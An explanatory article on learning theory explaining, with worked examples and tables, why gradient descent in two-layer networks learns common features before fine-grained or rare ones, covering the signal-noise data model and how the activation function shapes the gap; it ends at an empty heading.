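# Why gradient descent learns common features before fine-grained ones in two-layer networks

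## What does it mean for a network to learn one feature before another?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. The examples usually contain more than one clue to the right label, and the network learns these clues at different speeds. Researchers have proved that small networks first learn the clues present in most examples of a class, and learn those present in only a small part of the class later or never.

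*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier that separates cats from dogs. Most cats share an ear shape that dogs lack. The texture of a Persian cat's fur also identifies it as a cat, but only Persians have that texture. A close-up photograph of the fur shows no ears, so a network that has learned ears but not fur has no learned feature to classify it by.

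Cat and dog are superclasses, and each breed is a subclass. Coarse labels give only the superclass, while fine labels give the breed. The ear shape is a common feature because most examples of the class contain it. The fur is a fine-grained feature because it identifies a single subclass. An ordinary photograph that shows the ears is an easy sample. The close-up is a hard sample because it lacks the common feature and can be identified only by its fine-grained feature.

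### The network and its training

The theorems concern a network with two layers. Its input $X$ is an image cut into $P$ patches $x_1, \dots, x_P$, each a list of $d$ numbers. A neuron is a weight vector $w$, also a list of $d$ numbers. The neuron takes the inner product $\langle w, x_p\rangle$ with each patch (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up), which is large when the patch points in the same direction as $w$. It passes the result through an activation function $\sigma$. The network then adds everything up into a score for each class $c$:

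$$F_c(X)=\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sigma\big(\langle w_{c,r},x_p\rangle\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of neurons for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The weight vectors form the first layer and the sum is the second. Hong and colleagues keep the second layer fixed, so training changes only the weight vectors. They also add a small negative number, the bias, inside the activation so that weak responses to noise become zero.

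The usual activation is the ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear activation, the whole network would be linear. Proofs often use a polynomial instead because it is easier to analyze, though ReLU is closer to practice. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen et al., 2022) uses $\max(0,z)^q$ with $q>2$, and *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (Zou, Cao et al., 2023) uses $z^2$. These activations exaggerate differences between inner products. With $q=3$, for example, doubling a positive inner product multiplies the output by eight. Zou and colleagues chose $z^2$ because it makes feature learning easier to distinguish from noise learning.

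Training needs a measure of error, the loss. The network first turns its scores into probabilities,

$$p_c(X)=\frac{e^{F_c(X)}}{\sum_k e^{F_k(X)}},$$

and the cross-entropy loss on an example with true label $y$ is $-\log p_y(X)$. With two classes this equals the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the lead of the right score over the wrong one. A tie costs 0.69. A lead of 5 costs less than 0.01.

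Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step it computes how the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Stochastic gradient descent does the same with a batch of examples at a time instead of the whole training set. Hong and colleagues analyze the stochastic version. For a batch of $N$ examples and a step size $\eta$, the update to one neuron of class $c$ is

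$$w_{c,r}\leftarrow w_{c,r}+\frac{\eta}{NP}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\mathbb{1}[y_n=c]-p_c(X_n)\big)\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sigma'\big(\langle w_{c,r},x_{n,p}\rangle\big)\,x_{n,p}.$$

The bias also goes inside $\sigma'$. The term $\mathbb{1}[y_n=c]$ is 1 when example $n$ has label $c$ and 0 otherwise. The bracket around it is the residual, which measures how far the example still is from a perfect fit. For a cat photograph and a cat neuron, the residual is $1-p_{\text{cat}}$, which is about one half when training starts and close to zero once the network gives the correct label a probability close to 1. For ReLU, the slope $\sigma'$ is 1 if the neuron responds to the patch and 0 if it does not. So for examples of the neuron's own class, each step adds to the weight vector a little of each patch that the neuron responds to, and adds more when the network still fits the example badly. For examples of the other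 class, the residual is negative, so the step subtracts those patches instead.

In all these papers, the weights start as small random draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The scores are then close to zero, and each neuron's weights point, by chance, slightly toward some directions and away from others.

### Features as directions

In this theory, a feature is a fixed direction in the input space, a vector $v$, whose presence in an example carries information about the label. Hong and colleagues assume that all features have length one and are perpendicular to each other. A patch contains a feature if it equals $v$, up to a small change in length, plus random noise. A feature like ear shape is surely not a single direction in raw pixels, so Hong and colleagues suggest thinking of each patch as the output of an intermediate layer in a larger network, where this assumption is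 more plausible.

The alignment of a neuron with a feature is the inner product $\langle w, v\rangle$, and it measures how far the neuron has learned the feature. This measure is natural because, as Cao and colleagues show, each gradient descent step only adds multiples of training patches, so a weight vector is always its starting value plus some amount of the feature and some amount of each example's noise. The amount of the feature is approximately the growth in alignment. The amounts of noise measure noise memorization, in which the network fits a training example through that example's own random noise, which doesn't help it classify new examples. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) explain in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* that, roughly, one neuron with an alignment of order 1 is enough to classify the examples that contain the feature.

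Suppose a network has one ReLU neuron per class, no bias, and three features to learn: cat ears, Persian fur and dog ears. The cat neuron starts with an alignment of 0.01 to both cat ears and Persian fur. Training raises its alignment to 2.0 with cat ears and 0.1 with Persian fur, and the dog neuron reaches 2.0 with dog ears. The network then receives two pictures of a Persian cat. Each contains a faint patch that resembles dog ears, at 0.15 of full strength, so the dog score is $0.15 \times 2.0 = 0.3$ for both.

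| Picture | Cat score | Dog score | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole animal (ears and fur) | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| Close-up of fur | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

The network's alignment with fur grew tenfold during training, but it still classifies the close-up as a dog. Whether it "learned" fur depends on how we define learning.

### Earlier, more strongly, or only

"The network learns the common feature first" may mean that it learns the common feature earlier than the fine-grained one, learns it more strongly, or never learns the fine-grained one. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

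"Earlier" compares times. If alignment with ears reaches 1 at step 100 and alignment with fur reaches 1 at step 5,000, the network learned ears earlier, and by the end it knows both. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, give a clean case, using "feature" more broadly for any property that one can compute from the input. They trained a four-layer network on strings of 32 binary digits to report two things: the value of one digit, and whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network mastered the single digit almost at once and the odd-or-even question much later, yet it ended with perfect accuracy on both. (The features differed in difficulty there, and both labels were available on every example, so this is no test of frequency.)

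The order can also be more complicated than one feature followed by another. *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026) tracks networks as they train on regression problems that combine a general rule with rare exceptions. Information about the exceptions appears early, recedes while the network learns the rule, and later returns. A researcher who checked only midway through training would conclude that the rule came first.

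"More strongly" compares sizes at the end of training. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the network's last hidden layer than the hard one, although accuracy on both was perfect. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it. But the feature learned first does not always end up stronger. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) pairs an easy feature that predicts the label poorly (a predictivity of 0.65) with a harder one that predicts it well (0.9). The network learned the easy feature first, then relied on it less as it learned the harder one.

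Most of the two-layer theorems prove the strongest claim, that the network learns only the common features. Zou and colleagues show that standard training learns the common features, fits the remaining examples by memorizing their noise, and never discovers the rare features. Hong and colleagues prove that fine-grained features go unlearned only for training times up to a polynomial in the dimension $d$. Their network still responds to a fine-grained feature, but more weakly than to the common one by a factor of roughly the number of subclasses. That response is too weak to decide the answer, as with the fur in the table.

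A network can also learn only one of two features when both are equally common. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, describe a class with two equally frequent features, much as a car can be recognized by its headlights or its wheels. In their example, 80% of the images show both features, 10% show only the first and 10% show only the second. The network learns one feature, uses it to classify 90% of the images, and memorizes the rest, so it reaches 100% accuracy in training but 90% on new images. The random starting weights determine which feature it learns, so frequency alone cannot explain why a network learns only one.

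A network's size can also affect whether it learns the rarer feature at all. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial tasks at controlled frequencies. The models learned tasks in order of frequency, but only the larger ones went on to learn the rare tasks.

### Common and fine-grained are different ideas

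A feature is common or rare according to the share of a class's examples that contain it, while "fine-grained" describes its place in the hierarchy of labels. Fine-grained features are rare within a class when the labels are coarse. Suppose the class "cat" covers 50 breeds in equal numbers. Nearly every picture in the class shows cat ears, but only 2% show Persian fur. If we label the same pictures by breed instead, every ordinary picture in the class "Persian" shows both features, so the fur is as common as the ears.

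A feature can be rare without being fine-grained. Shen and colleagues imagine a set of cow photographs in which most cows face right. The left-facing view is rare, but left-facing cows would not be treated as a subclass. Zou and colleagues also define their two kinds of feature by frequency alone. A common feature appears with probability $1-\rho$, and a rare one with a small probability $\rho$. A fine-grained feature can also be common, as Persian fur would be if 80% of the cats were Persians. Hong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming many subclasses of equal size.

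How quickly a network learns a feature depends on the feature's strength as well as its frequency, as Shen, Bubeck and colleagues note in their lecture slides *Understanding neural network training from the perspective of feature learning*. Strength is the length of the feature's vector in the examples. Most of the theorems hold it equal across features, so that frequency determines which is learned first.

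### Where the errors fall

The order matters because some examples lack the common feature, as when a picture of a cat doesn't show its ears. A network that has learned only the common feature makes its mistakes on those examples. For coarse labels, Hong and colleagues prove that the error on easy samples shrinks toward zero as the dimension grows, while the error on hard samples stays above a fixed constant. In the setting of Zou and colleagues, the overall test error is proportional to $\rho$, the fraction of examples that lack the common feature, so it can be low even when the network only guesses on those examples. If 2% of pictures lack the common feature and the network guesses between two labels on those, it still scores 99%.

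Errors in trained systems are similarly concentrated. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) tests two systems that each inflect Japanese verbs with about 98% accuracy, and finds that their errors cluster in rare subclasses. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) observes more generally that models trained for average performance often do worse on important subclasses that have no labels of their own.

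In medicine, the neglected subclass may be the one that matters most. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.87 overall. It was 0.94 on patients with a chest drain, who made up 80% of the pneumothorax cases, and 0.77 on patients without one. A chest drain treats the condition, so the network did worse on the untreated patients, whose lives are in danger.

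These scores come from finished networks, so they don't show the order in which the networks learned anything. Rarity is also not the only possible explanation for them, since drains are easy to see and the drain cases had better labels. In a second set of X-rays, of bones and joints, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a rare subclass that was easy for the network. Images with metal hardware made up 11% of the abnormal cases, and the network scored 0.98 on them, compared with 0.91 overall.

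## What is the signal-noise data model?

The signal-noise data model is a way to generate artificial inputs in which some patches hold features and the rest hold random numbers unrelated to the label. Most of the theorems about the order in which a network learns features use this model. Theorists choose the features, how often each one appears and what else an input contains. With real data, such as a set of chest X-rays, it is hard to prove anything about learning order because nobody can list every feature or count how many images contain each one.

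### The smallest version

Cao and colleagues use a version with two patches and a single feature, a fixed vector $\mu$. Each example takes three steps to make:

1. Toss a fair coin to choose the label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$.
2. Set one patch to $y\mu$, so that it holds $\mu$ in positive examples and $-\mu$ in negative ones.
3. Fill the other patch with a noise vector $\xi$, whose $d$ entries are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, after subtracting any part of it that points along $\mu$.

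The subtraction makes the noise exactly perpendicular to the feature. A rule that uses only the sign of the feature patch classifies every example correctly.

The noise vector has a length of about $\sigma_p\sqrt d$, so Cao and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as $\|\mu\|/(\sigma_p\sqrt d)$. For example, if $d$ is 10,000 and each noise entry has standard deviation 0.01, the entries are small but the whole noise patch has length about 1. A feature of length 1 then gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.

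A network can fit training examples like these by learning $\mu$ or by memorizing the noise. Noise memorization gives perfect training accuracy but random guesses on new data. The data model includes the noise patch to make memorization possible.

### Why noise vectors hardly overlap

In high dimension, the noise vectors of different examples almost never resemble each other, which makes it easier to fit each example through its own noise. The inner product of two noise vectors is a sum of $d$ products, about half of them positive and half negative, so most of the sum cancels and it grows only like $\sqrt d$. The squared length of a noise vector is a sum of $d$ squares, which cannot cancel, so it grows like $d$. The cosine of the angle between two noise vectors is therefore around $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.1 for $d=100$ and 0.01 for $d=10{,}000$.

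Cao and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for a whole training set of $n$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every noise vector has a squared length between half and one and a half times $\sigma_p^2 d$, and every pair satisfies

$$|\langle \xi_i,\xi_j\rangle|\le 2\sigma_p^2\sqrt{d\,\log(4n^2/\delta)}.$$

For 100 examples, a million dimensions and $\delta=0.01$, the bound on the right is less than 1% of $\sigma_p^2 d$.

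Small overlaps can still add up when there are many examples. With $n=100$ examples and $d=10{,}000$, a hundred overlaps of 0.01 could in the worst case sum to 1, which is as large as an example's response to its own noise. Shen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that $d$ is much larger than $n^2$, although they expect their results to hold whenever $d$ is much larger than $n$.

They also give a single neuron's weights for each way of fitting the data, in a network whose activation can give negative outputs. A weight vector proportional to the sum of all the features classifies every training example and every new example correctly. A weight vector proportional to $\sum_i y_i\xi_i$ classifies almost every training example correctly, because each example's noise lines up with its own term in the sum and barely lines up with the others. These weights are useless on a new example, whose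 noise lines up with none of the terms. The network can represent both solutions, so we can't predict from its size which one it will reach and have to follow gradient descent step by step.

### Following a neuron with a few numbers

That would be hopeless if we had to follow every weight, but we only need to know how much of the feature and of each example's noise a neuron has picked up. For a neuron of the positive class, Cao and colleagues write the weight vector at any moment as

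$$w = w^{(0)}+\gamma\,\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2},$$

where $w^{(0)}$ is the random starting vector. The divisions by squared length make the coefficients easy to read. Taking the inner product of both sides with $\mu$ leaves $\gamma$ plus the small starting alignment, because the noise is perpendicular to $\mu$. Taking it with $\xi_i$ leaves roughly $\beta_i$, because the other noise vectors hardly overlap with $\xi_i$. So $\gamma$ measures feature learning and $\beta_i$ measures how far the neuron has memorized example $i$.

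With 50 training examples and patches of 10,000 numbers, 51 coefficients describe everything training does to a neuron. They all start at zero. During training, $\gamma$ never decreases, and neither does $\beta_i$ for any example of the neuron's own class. The raw inner product between a neuron and a noise vector can rise and fall, which makes it harder to handle in a proof.

### How the model grew

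Allen-Zhu and Li designed the patch model to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks can improve accuracy. They trained ten copies of ResNet-34, an image classifier with 34 layers, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The copies differed only in their random seeds. Each reached about 71.7% accuracy, but the average of their outputs reached 76.9%. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on Gaussian inputs, which most earlier theory had assumed, averaging did not help. They concluded that the gain comes from structure in the data, and they designed the model's inputs to have that structure.

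In the "multi-view" model, each of $k$ classes has two features, and all features are unit vectors perpendicular to each other. Each example has $k^2$ patches. Most examples contain both features of their class at full strength. The rest, called single-view examples, contain one at full strength and only a trace of the other. Both kinds can also contain features of other classes, at less than half strength.

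Allen-Zhu and Li also added feature noise to these inputs, which consists of faint copies of features in patches where they do not belong. For instance, a car's headlight may look a little like a cat's eye. With 100 classes there are 10,000 patches, and each may contain up to 0.001 of a given feature. A linear classifier adds these copies up to as much as 10, far more than a true feature of strength 1. Allen-Zhu and Li's smoothed ReLU raises small responses to the fourth power, which makes the copies negligible and gives a nonlinear network a real advantage on this data.

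The two-patch model of Cao and colleagues removes nearly all of this. It adds an adjustable signal-to-noise ratio, which they used to locate a sharp boundary between learning the feature and memorizing the noise.

Neither model has examples whose only feature is a rare one. Shen and colleagues added such examples. Their data has $K$ features with frequencies $\rho_1\ge\rho_2\ge\dots\ge\rho_K$, and each example contains exactly one of them, so an example with a rare feature has no common feature that could help classify it. One other patch holds "dominant noise", a Gaussian vector strong enough to compete with the feature, and the remaining patches can hold feature noise that points to the wrong class. Shen and colleagues used this model to study data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the examples, such as mirror images. They assume these changes can turn a frequent feature into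 a rare one, as when a flip turns a right-facing cow into a left-facing one.

Zou and colleagues drop that assumption, since flipping or rotating an image of a brown cow doesn't produce a black one. They give each class one common and one rare feature and assume almost nothing about how the two are related. Their feature noise consists only of common features, which can come from either class. A network that has never learned the rare feature may recognize nothing in a new example except a faint common feature of the wrong class.

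*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) uses a model with common, rare and extremely rare features. For example, a set of cat pictures may show faces much more often than tails. The model also has one patch of strong Gaussian noise and weaker Gaussian noise in the background. Oh and Yun needed three levels of rarity because they compare three training methods, each of which learns features down to a different level of rarity.

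In all these versions, a class's features are on the same level, with no subclasses. Hong and colleagues added a hierarchy of two superclasses, which we can write as $+$ for cats and $-$ for dogs, each with $k$ subclasses of equal size. Each superclass $y$ has a common feature $v_y$, and each of its subclasses $c$ has a fine-grained feature $v_{y,c}$. An easy sample has several patches with the common feature, several with the fine-grained feature, and weak noise in the rest. A hard sample has noise in place of the common feature. It also has distracting patches: a few with a faint copy of the *other* superclass's common feature, and one with much stronger noise.

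| Model | Features per class | Features in one example | What the other patches hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Two | Both in most examples; one and a trace of the other in the rest | Noise, feature noise, weaker features of other classes |
| Cao and colleagues | One | That feature | One patch of noise |
| Shen and colleagues | $K$, from frequent to rare | Exactly one | One patch of strong noise; feature noise for the wrong class |
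| Zou and colleagues | One common, one rare | Exactly one | Noise; faint common features of either class |
| Oh and Yun | $K$, in three levels of rarity | Exactly one | One patch of strong noise with a faint common feature; weak noise |
| Hong and colleagues | One common, one per subclass | Easy: the common one and its subclass's. Hard: only its subclass's | Weak noise; in hard samples, also the two distractions |

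Hong and colleagues' model also differs from the others in using only easy samples for training and keeping the hard ones for testing. Every training example therefore contains a common feature, and the network can fit all of them without using any fine-grained feature. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this shows the bias "in an exaggerated fashion", but argue that easy samples make up most real data. They also use more than $d$ examples in every training step, whereas the other models that compare learning with memorization have many fewer training examples than dimensions. This leaves the network little opportunity to memorize any one example, so their result is about frequency alone.

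### One input written out

Here is a small input in the style of Hong and colleagues. Each patch has eight numbers, and each superclass has two subclasses. To keep things readable, each feature is simply one of the eight coordinates: cat ears ($v_+$), dog ears ($v_-$), Persian fur ($v_{+,1}$), Siamese markings ($v_{+,2}$), poodle curls ($v_{-,1}$) and beagle coat ($v_{-,2}$). The last two coordinates belong to no feature. The input has six patches, and the weak noise has standard deviation 0.01. This is an easy sample of a Persian cat:

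| Patch | Cat ears | Dog ears | Persian fur | Siamese markings | Poodle curls | Beagle coat | Unused | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: noise | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| 2: common feature | 1.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 3: noise | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 4: fine-grained feature | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
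| 5: noise | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 6: noise | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

To make a hard sample from it, we replace three patches and leave the others alone:

| Patch | Cat ears | Dog ears | Persian fur | Siamese markings | Poodle curls | Beagle coat | Unused | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: now noise | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
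| 5: now feature noise | 0.00 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 6: now strong noise | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.13 | −0.11 | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

We can run both samples through the small network from the first section. Its cat neuron has alignment 2.0 with cat ears and 0.1 with Persian fur, and its dog neuron has alignment 2.0 with dog ears. On the easy sample, the cat score is 2.16 and the dog score is 0.04. On the hard sample, the cat score drops to 0.14 and the dog score rises to 0.52, so the network classifies it as a dog. Of that 0.52, 0.32 comes from the faint dog ears in patch 5 and 0.18 from the strong noise in patch 6.

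This outcome depends on the distractions. If we remove only the cat ears from the easy sample, the cat score is still 0.14 but the dog score is only 0.04, so the network is right. Its weak response to fur is enough when nothing competes with it. The large error that Hong and colleagues prove for hard samples therefore comes from both the network's weak response to fine-grained features, which they prove follows from training on coarse labels, and the misleading content of hard samples, which they assume as part of the data model. That assumption is plausible for photographs, which are full of clutter.

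### What the model leaves out

One objection to this model is that its data is artificial. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) proposes a more general theory of feature learning in two-layer networks and criticizes earlier analyses for relying on special architectures and optimizers, and on inputs assumed to be perpendicular for convenience.

The assumption that features are perpendicular is probably the most important simplification. In the model of Hong and colleagues, Persian fur has no more in common with the fur of another long-haired breed than with a dog's ears. A step that strengthens one feature leaves all the others unchanged, which makes the mathematics manageable. Real features overlap, and learning one may speed up or slow down another. Allen-Zhu and Li say that their proof extends easily to features that are nearly perpendicular, but that doesn't cover two breeds with similar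 coats. Some newer work allows overlap. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares gradient descent with the optimizers Adam and Muon on data where each class's feature has two parts. In its six-class example, one part lies in a coordinate that belongs only to that class, and the other lies in three coordinates shared by all six classes. Six directions cannot all be perpendicular in three coordinates, so some of the features must overlap.

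The signal-noise model also gives the network each feature as a single direction. A real network builds an ear detector out of detectors for edges and curves, and a fine-grained feature may need more of these steps than a common one. If we read the patches as the output of a deeper network's middle layer, as Hong and colleagues suggest, we have to assume that the earlier layers have already learned common and rare features equally well, which the model cannot test.

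The model's noise is also simpler than real noise. It is Gaussian, the same for every class, and usually constructed to be perpendicular to every feature. Backgrounds in photographs often depend on the class; most pictures of cows, for example, contain grass. Shen and colleagues sketch how their analysis would change if a misleading pattern like grass appeared in many examples, mostly of one class, but they do not prove a theorem about it. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) starts from evidence that noise in real datasets differs between classes, and multiplies the random vector in the noise patch by a matrix that depends on the label. The noise then carries some information about the class, so memorizing noise is no longer clearly separate from learning something useful.

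The theorems describe what happens as the dimension $d$ grows without limit, and their conditions can be extreme. Zou and colleagues require $d$ to grow faster than $n^6$. With 10,000 training examples, their scalings give about 10 examples with the rare feature, noise patches about ten times as long as a feature, and patches of well over $10^{24}$ numbers. By comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li's illustration of a patch in practice has 48 numbers at the first layer of a network and 1,024 at the second. In the appendix of Hong and colleagues, the number of subclasses must exceed roughly $\log^{20} d$ but stay below $d^{0.4}$. If we set the hidden constants to one, both conditions can hold only when $d$ is above about $10^{122}$. Zou's and Hong's teams both say that other parameter choices would work too, and proofs of this kind often hold well outside the range in which they are convenient to write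 down. But the theorems alone give no reason to expect the effect at ordinary sizes, so we need experiments to test for it there.

Hong and colleagues respond to the criticism that their setting is artificial by saying that it matches that of earlier papers. They believe such restrictions are necessary to keep the problem tractable with the few analytic tools available. Shen and colleagues list their own simplifications and say that none seems essential, though removing some would take a lot of technical work. These replies explain why the proofs make such assumptions, but they aren't evidence that photographs resemble the model.

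Allen-Zhu and Li offer some evidence that real images contain several separate clues to the same label, as the model assumes. They took the output of a middle layer of a trained image network and trained new networks on only part of it. The new networks scored 81.2% on CIFAR-100 with all 160 channels (separate maps of the image, each responding to a different pattern) and 80.1% with one eighth of them. A much narrower network lost more, falling from 76.1% to 70.8%. The experiment doesn't show how often each clue appears, which the theorems about learning order depend on.

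## Why does a common feature grow faster under gradient descent?

Each step of gradient descent adds to a neuron a little of every patch that the neuron responds to. A feature found in 1,000 training examples is added 1,000 times per step, while one found in 10 examples is added only 10 times, so the common feature grows faster. The eventual effect depends mostly on the activation function, which can leave this difference in speed as it is or turn it into a much larger difference in what the network has learned.

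### The growth law

Let $\mu$ be a feature as it appears in the examples, so that its length $s$ is the feature's strength, and let $a=\langle w,\mu\rangle$ be a neuron's alignment with it. Take the update rule from the first section for a neuron of class $c$, leave out the bias, and form the inner product of both sides with $\mu$. With $r_n$ for the residual of example $n$, this gives

$$a\leftarrow a+\frac{\eta}{NP}\sum_{n=1}^{N}r_n\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sigma'\big(\langle w,x_{n,p}\rangle\big)\,\langle x_{n,p},\mu\rangle .$$

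The last factor determines which patches count. For a patch that holds $\mu$ it equals $s^2$, and the slope of the activation at that patch is $\sigma'(a)$. Suppose that a fraction $\rho$ of the class's examples contain the feature, in one patch each, and that these examples all have the same residual $r$. Their contributions add up to

$$\Delta a=\tilde\eta\;\rho\;s^2\;r\;\sigma'(a),$$

where $\tilde\eta$ is the step size times some constants (the class's share of the examples, and $1/P$). So the growth per step is frequency times strength squared times residual times the slope of the activation. Strength enters twice because the step adds a patch of length $s$, and we then measure the result against a vector of length $s$. A rare feature can therefore make up for its rarity if it is strong enough.

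Shen and colleagues derive the same law with strength 1 and the residual set to 1/2, its value at the start of training. If cat ears and Persian fur are equally strong, and a neuron starts out equally aligned with both, only their frequency $\rho$ differs.

### Which examples drop out

Most patches contribute nothing to a given alignment, because a patch that holds a different feature is perpendicular to $\mu$. For example, the ear patch in a photograph of a Persian cat doesn't change the alignment with fur.

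If a model's noise is perpendicular to the features, the noise patches drop out in the same way. Shen and colleagues instead use ordinary Gaussian noise, so each noise vector has a small component along every feature. That component is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the contributions of different examples mostly cancel. Shen and colleagues estimate that the noise is negligible at the start of training if $\sigma_\xi^q/\sqrt{nd}$ is much smaller than the feature's frequency $\rho$, where $\sigma_\xi$ is the length of a noise vector, $q$ is the power in the activation, $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the dimension. With noise of length 1, 100 examples and a million dimensions, $\sigma_\xi^q/\sqrt{nd}$ is 0.0001. The rarest feature that 100 examples can contain has frequency 0.01, which is a hundred times larger. Later in training the weights themselves depend on the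 noise, which makes the cancellation harder to prove, so they use a cruder bound without the $\sqrt n$. It gives 0.001 here, which is still small enough.

Each step also subtracts the patches of the other class, so how fast a neuron learns a feature found in both classes depends on the difference between the feature's frequencies in the two. Suppose 60% of cow photographs and 20% of the other photographs show grass. The cow neuron then learns grass as fast as it would learn a feature found in 40% of cow photographs and nowhere else. This is why the network can learn a background as if it were a feature of the class.

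A faint copy of a feature, at a fraction $\alpha$ of full strength, contributes $\alpha^q$ times as much as the full feature. For $\alpha=0.15$, this factor is 0.15 with ReLU ($q=1$) and about 0.003 with a cubic activation ($q=3$).

The remaining factor is the number of examples that contribute to each feature's growth. In the setting of Zou and colleagues, thousands of examples can contribute to a common feature, only a handful to a rare one, and exactly one to each noise vector. Noise vectors can be long, though, which lets some of them outgrow a rare feature.

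### Three activations, one worked example

Take two features of strength 1. One is in every example of the class ($\rho=1$) and the other in a tenth of them ($\rho=0.1$). Hold the residual at 1/2 and start both alignments at 0.01. If we measure time as the number of steps multiplied by the step size $\tilde\eta$, and the steps are small, the growth law becomes a differential equation:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\tfrac12\,\rho\,\sigma'(a).$$

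With ReLU, the slope is 1 for any positive alignment, so the common feature gains 0.5 per unit of time and the rare one gains 0.05. The common feature reaches 1 at about time 2, when the rare one has grown by 0.1. Both grow at a constant rate, so at any moment the common feature has gained ten times as much as the rare one.

With the quadratic activation $z^2$, the slope is $2a$, so the equation becomes $da/dt=\rho a$. The alignment grows faster as it gets larger, and the solution is the exponential $a(t)=0.01\,e^{\rho t}$. The common feature reaches 1 at time $\ln 100\approx4.6$. By then the rare one has reached only $0.01\,e^{0.46}\approx0.016$.

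With a cubic activation, $\max(0,z)^3$, the slope is $3a^2$ and growth is faster than exponential. The solution satisfies

$$\frac{1}{a(t)}=\frac{1}{a(0)}-1.5\,\rho\,t.$$

The right side starts at 100 and falls linearly, and the alignment rises sharply as the right side nears zero. The common feature's alignment grows from 0.01 to 0.02 by time 33, reaches 0.1 at time 60, and reaches 1 only 6 units later. Over the same period, the rare feature's alignment grows from 0.010 to 0.011.

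| Activation | Growth rate of $a$ | Common feature reaches 1 at time | Rare feature's alignment then | Rare feature reaches 1 at time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $0.5\rho$ | 2.0 | 0.11 | 20 |
| $z^2$ | $\rho a$ | 4.6 | 0.016 | 46 |
| $\max(0,z)^3$ | $1.5\rho a^2$ | 66 | 0.011 | 660 |

In every row, the rare feature takes ten times as long to learn as the common one. The rows differ in how much of the rare feature the network has learned by the time it has learned the common one. At that point, the common alignment is about 9 times the rare one with ReLU, 63 times with the quadratic activation, and 90 times with the cubic activation.

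The last column assumes that the residual stays at one half. This is roughly right if each example contains only one feature, as in the data of Shen's and Zou's teams, because learning the common feature doesn't help fit an example that lacks it. The assumption is wrong for the data of Hong's team, where every training example with fur also has ears.

The theorems show the same regimes. Hong and colleagues, who use ReLU, prove that a neuron that detects the common feature gains about $k$ times as much alignment per step as a neuron that detects a fine-grained one, where $k$ is the number of subclasses. This comparison relies on their negative bias, which keeps most neurons inactive. For each feature, a small group of neurons happens to start aligned enough to respond to that feature's patches and nothing else. These groups are about equal in size, so the untrained network responds equally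 to ears and fur. The same neurons stay active on their feature throughout training, so the imbalance between features comes entirely from growth in alignment.

Zou and colleagues use the quadratic activation, and early in training each step multiplies the alignment with a common feature by about $1+\eta$ and the alignment with a rare feature by about $1+\rho\eta$, up to constants. With 10,000 examples, their scaling gives a rare feature a frequency $\rho$ of 0.001. By the exponential formula, the alignment with such a feature grows by less than half a percent in the time that the alignment with a feature present in every example grows from 0.01 to 1.

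Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* that the take-off is abrupt for higher powers. They trained a two-layer network to reproduce a weighted sum of many functions, each depending on one direction of the input. The directions differ in weight rather than frequency, since every input contains all of them, but the weight multiplies the growth rate just as $\rho$ does here. The network has learned almost nothing of a direction until just before that direction's critical time, and almost all of it shortly after.

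### How small the weights start

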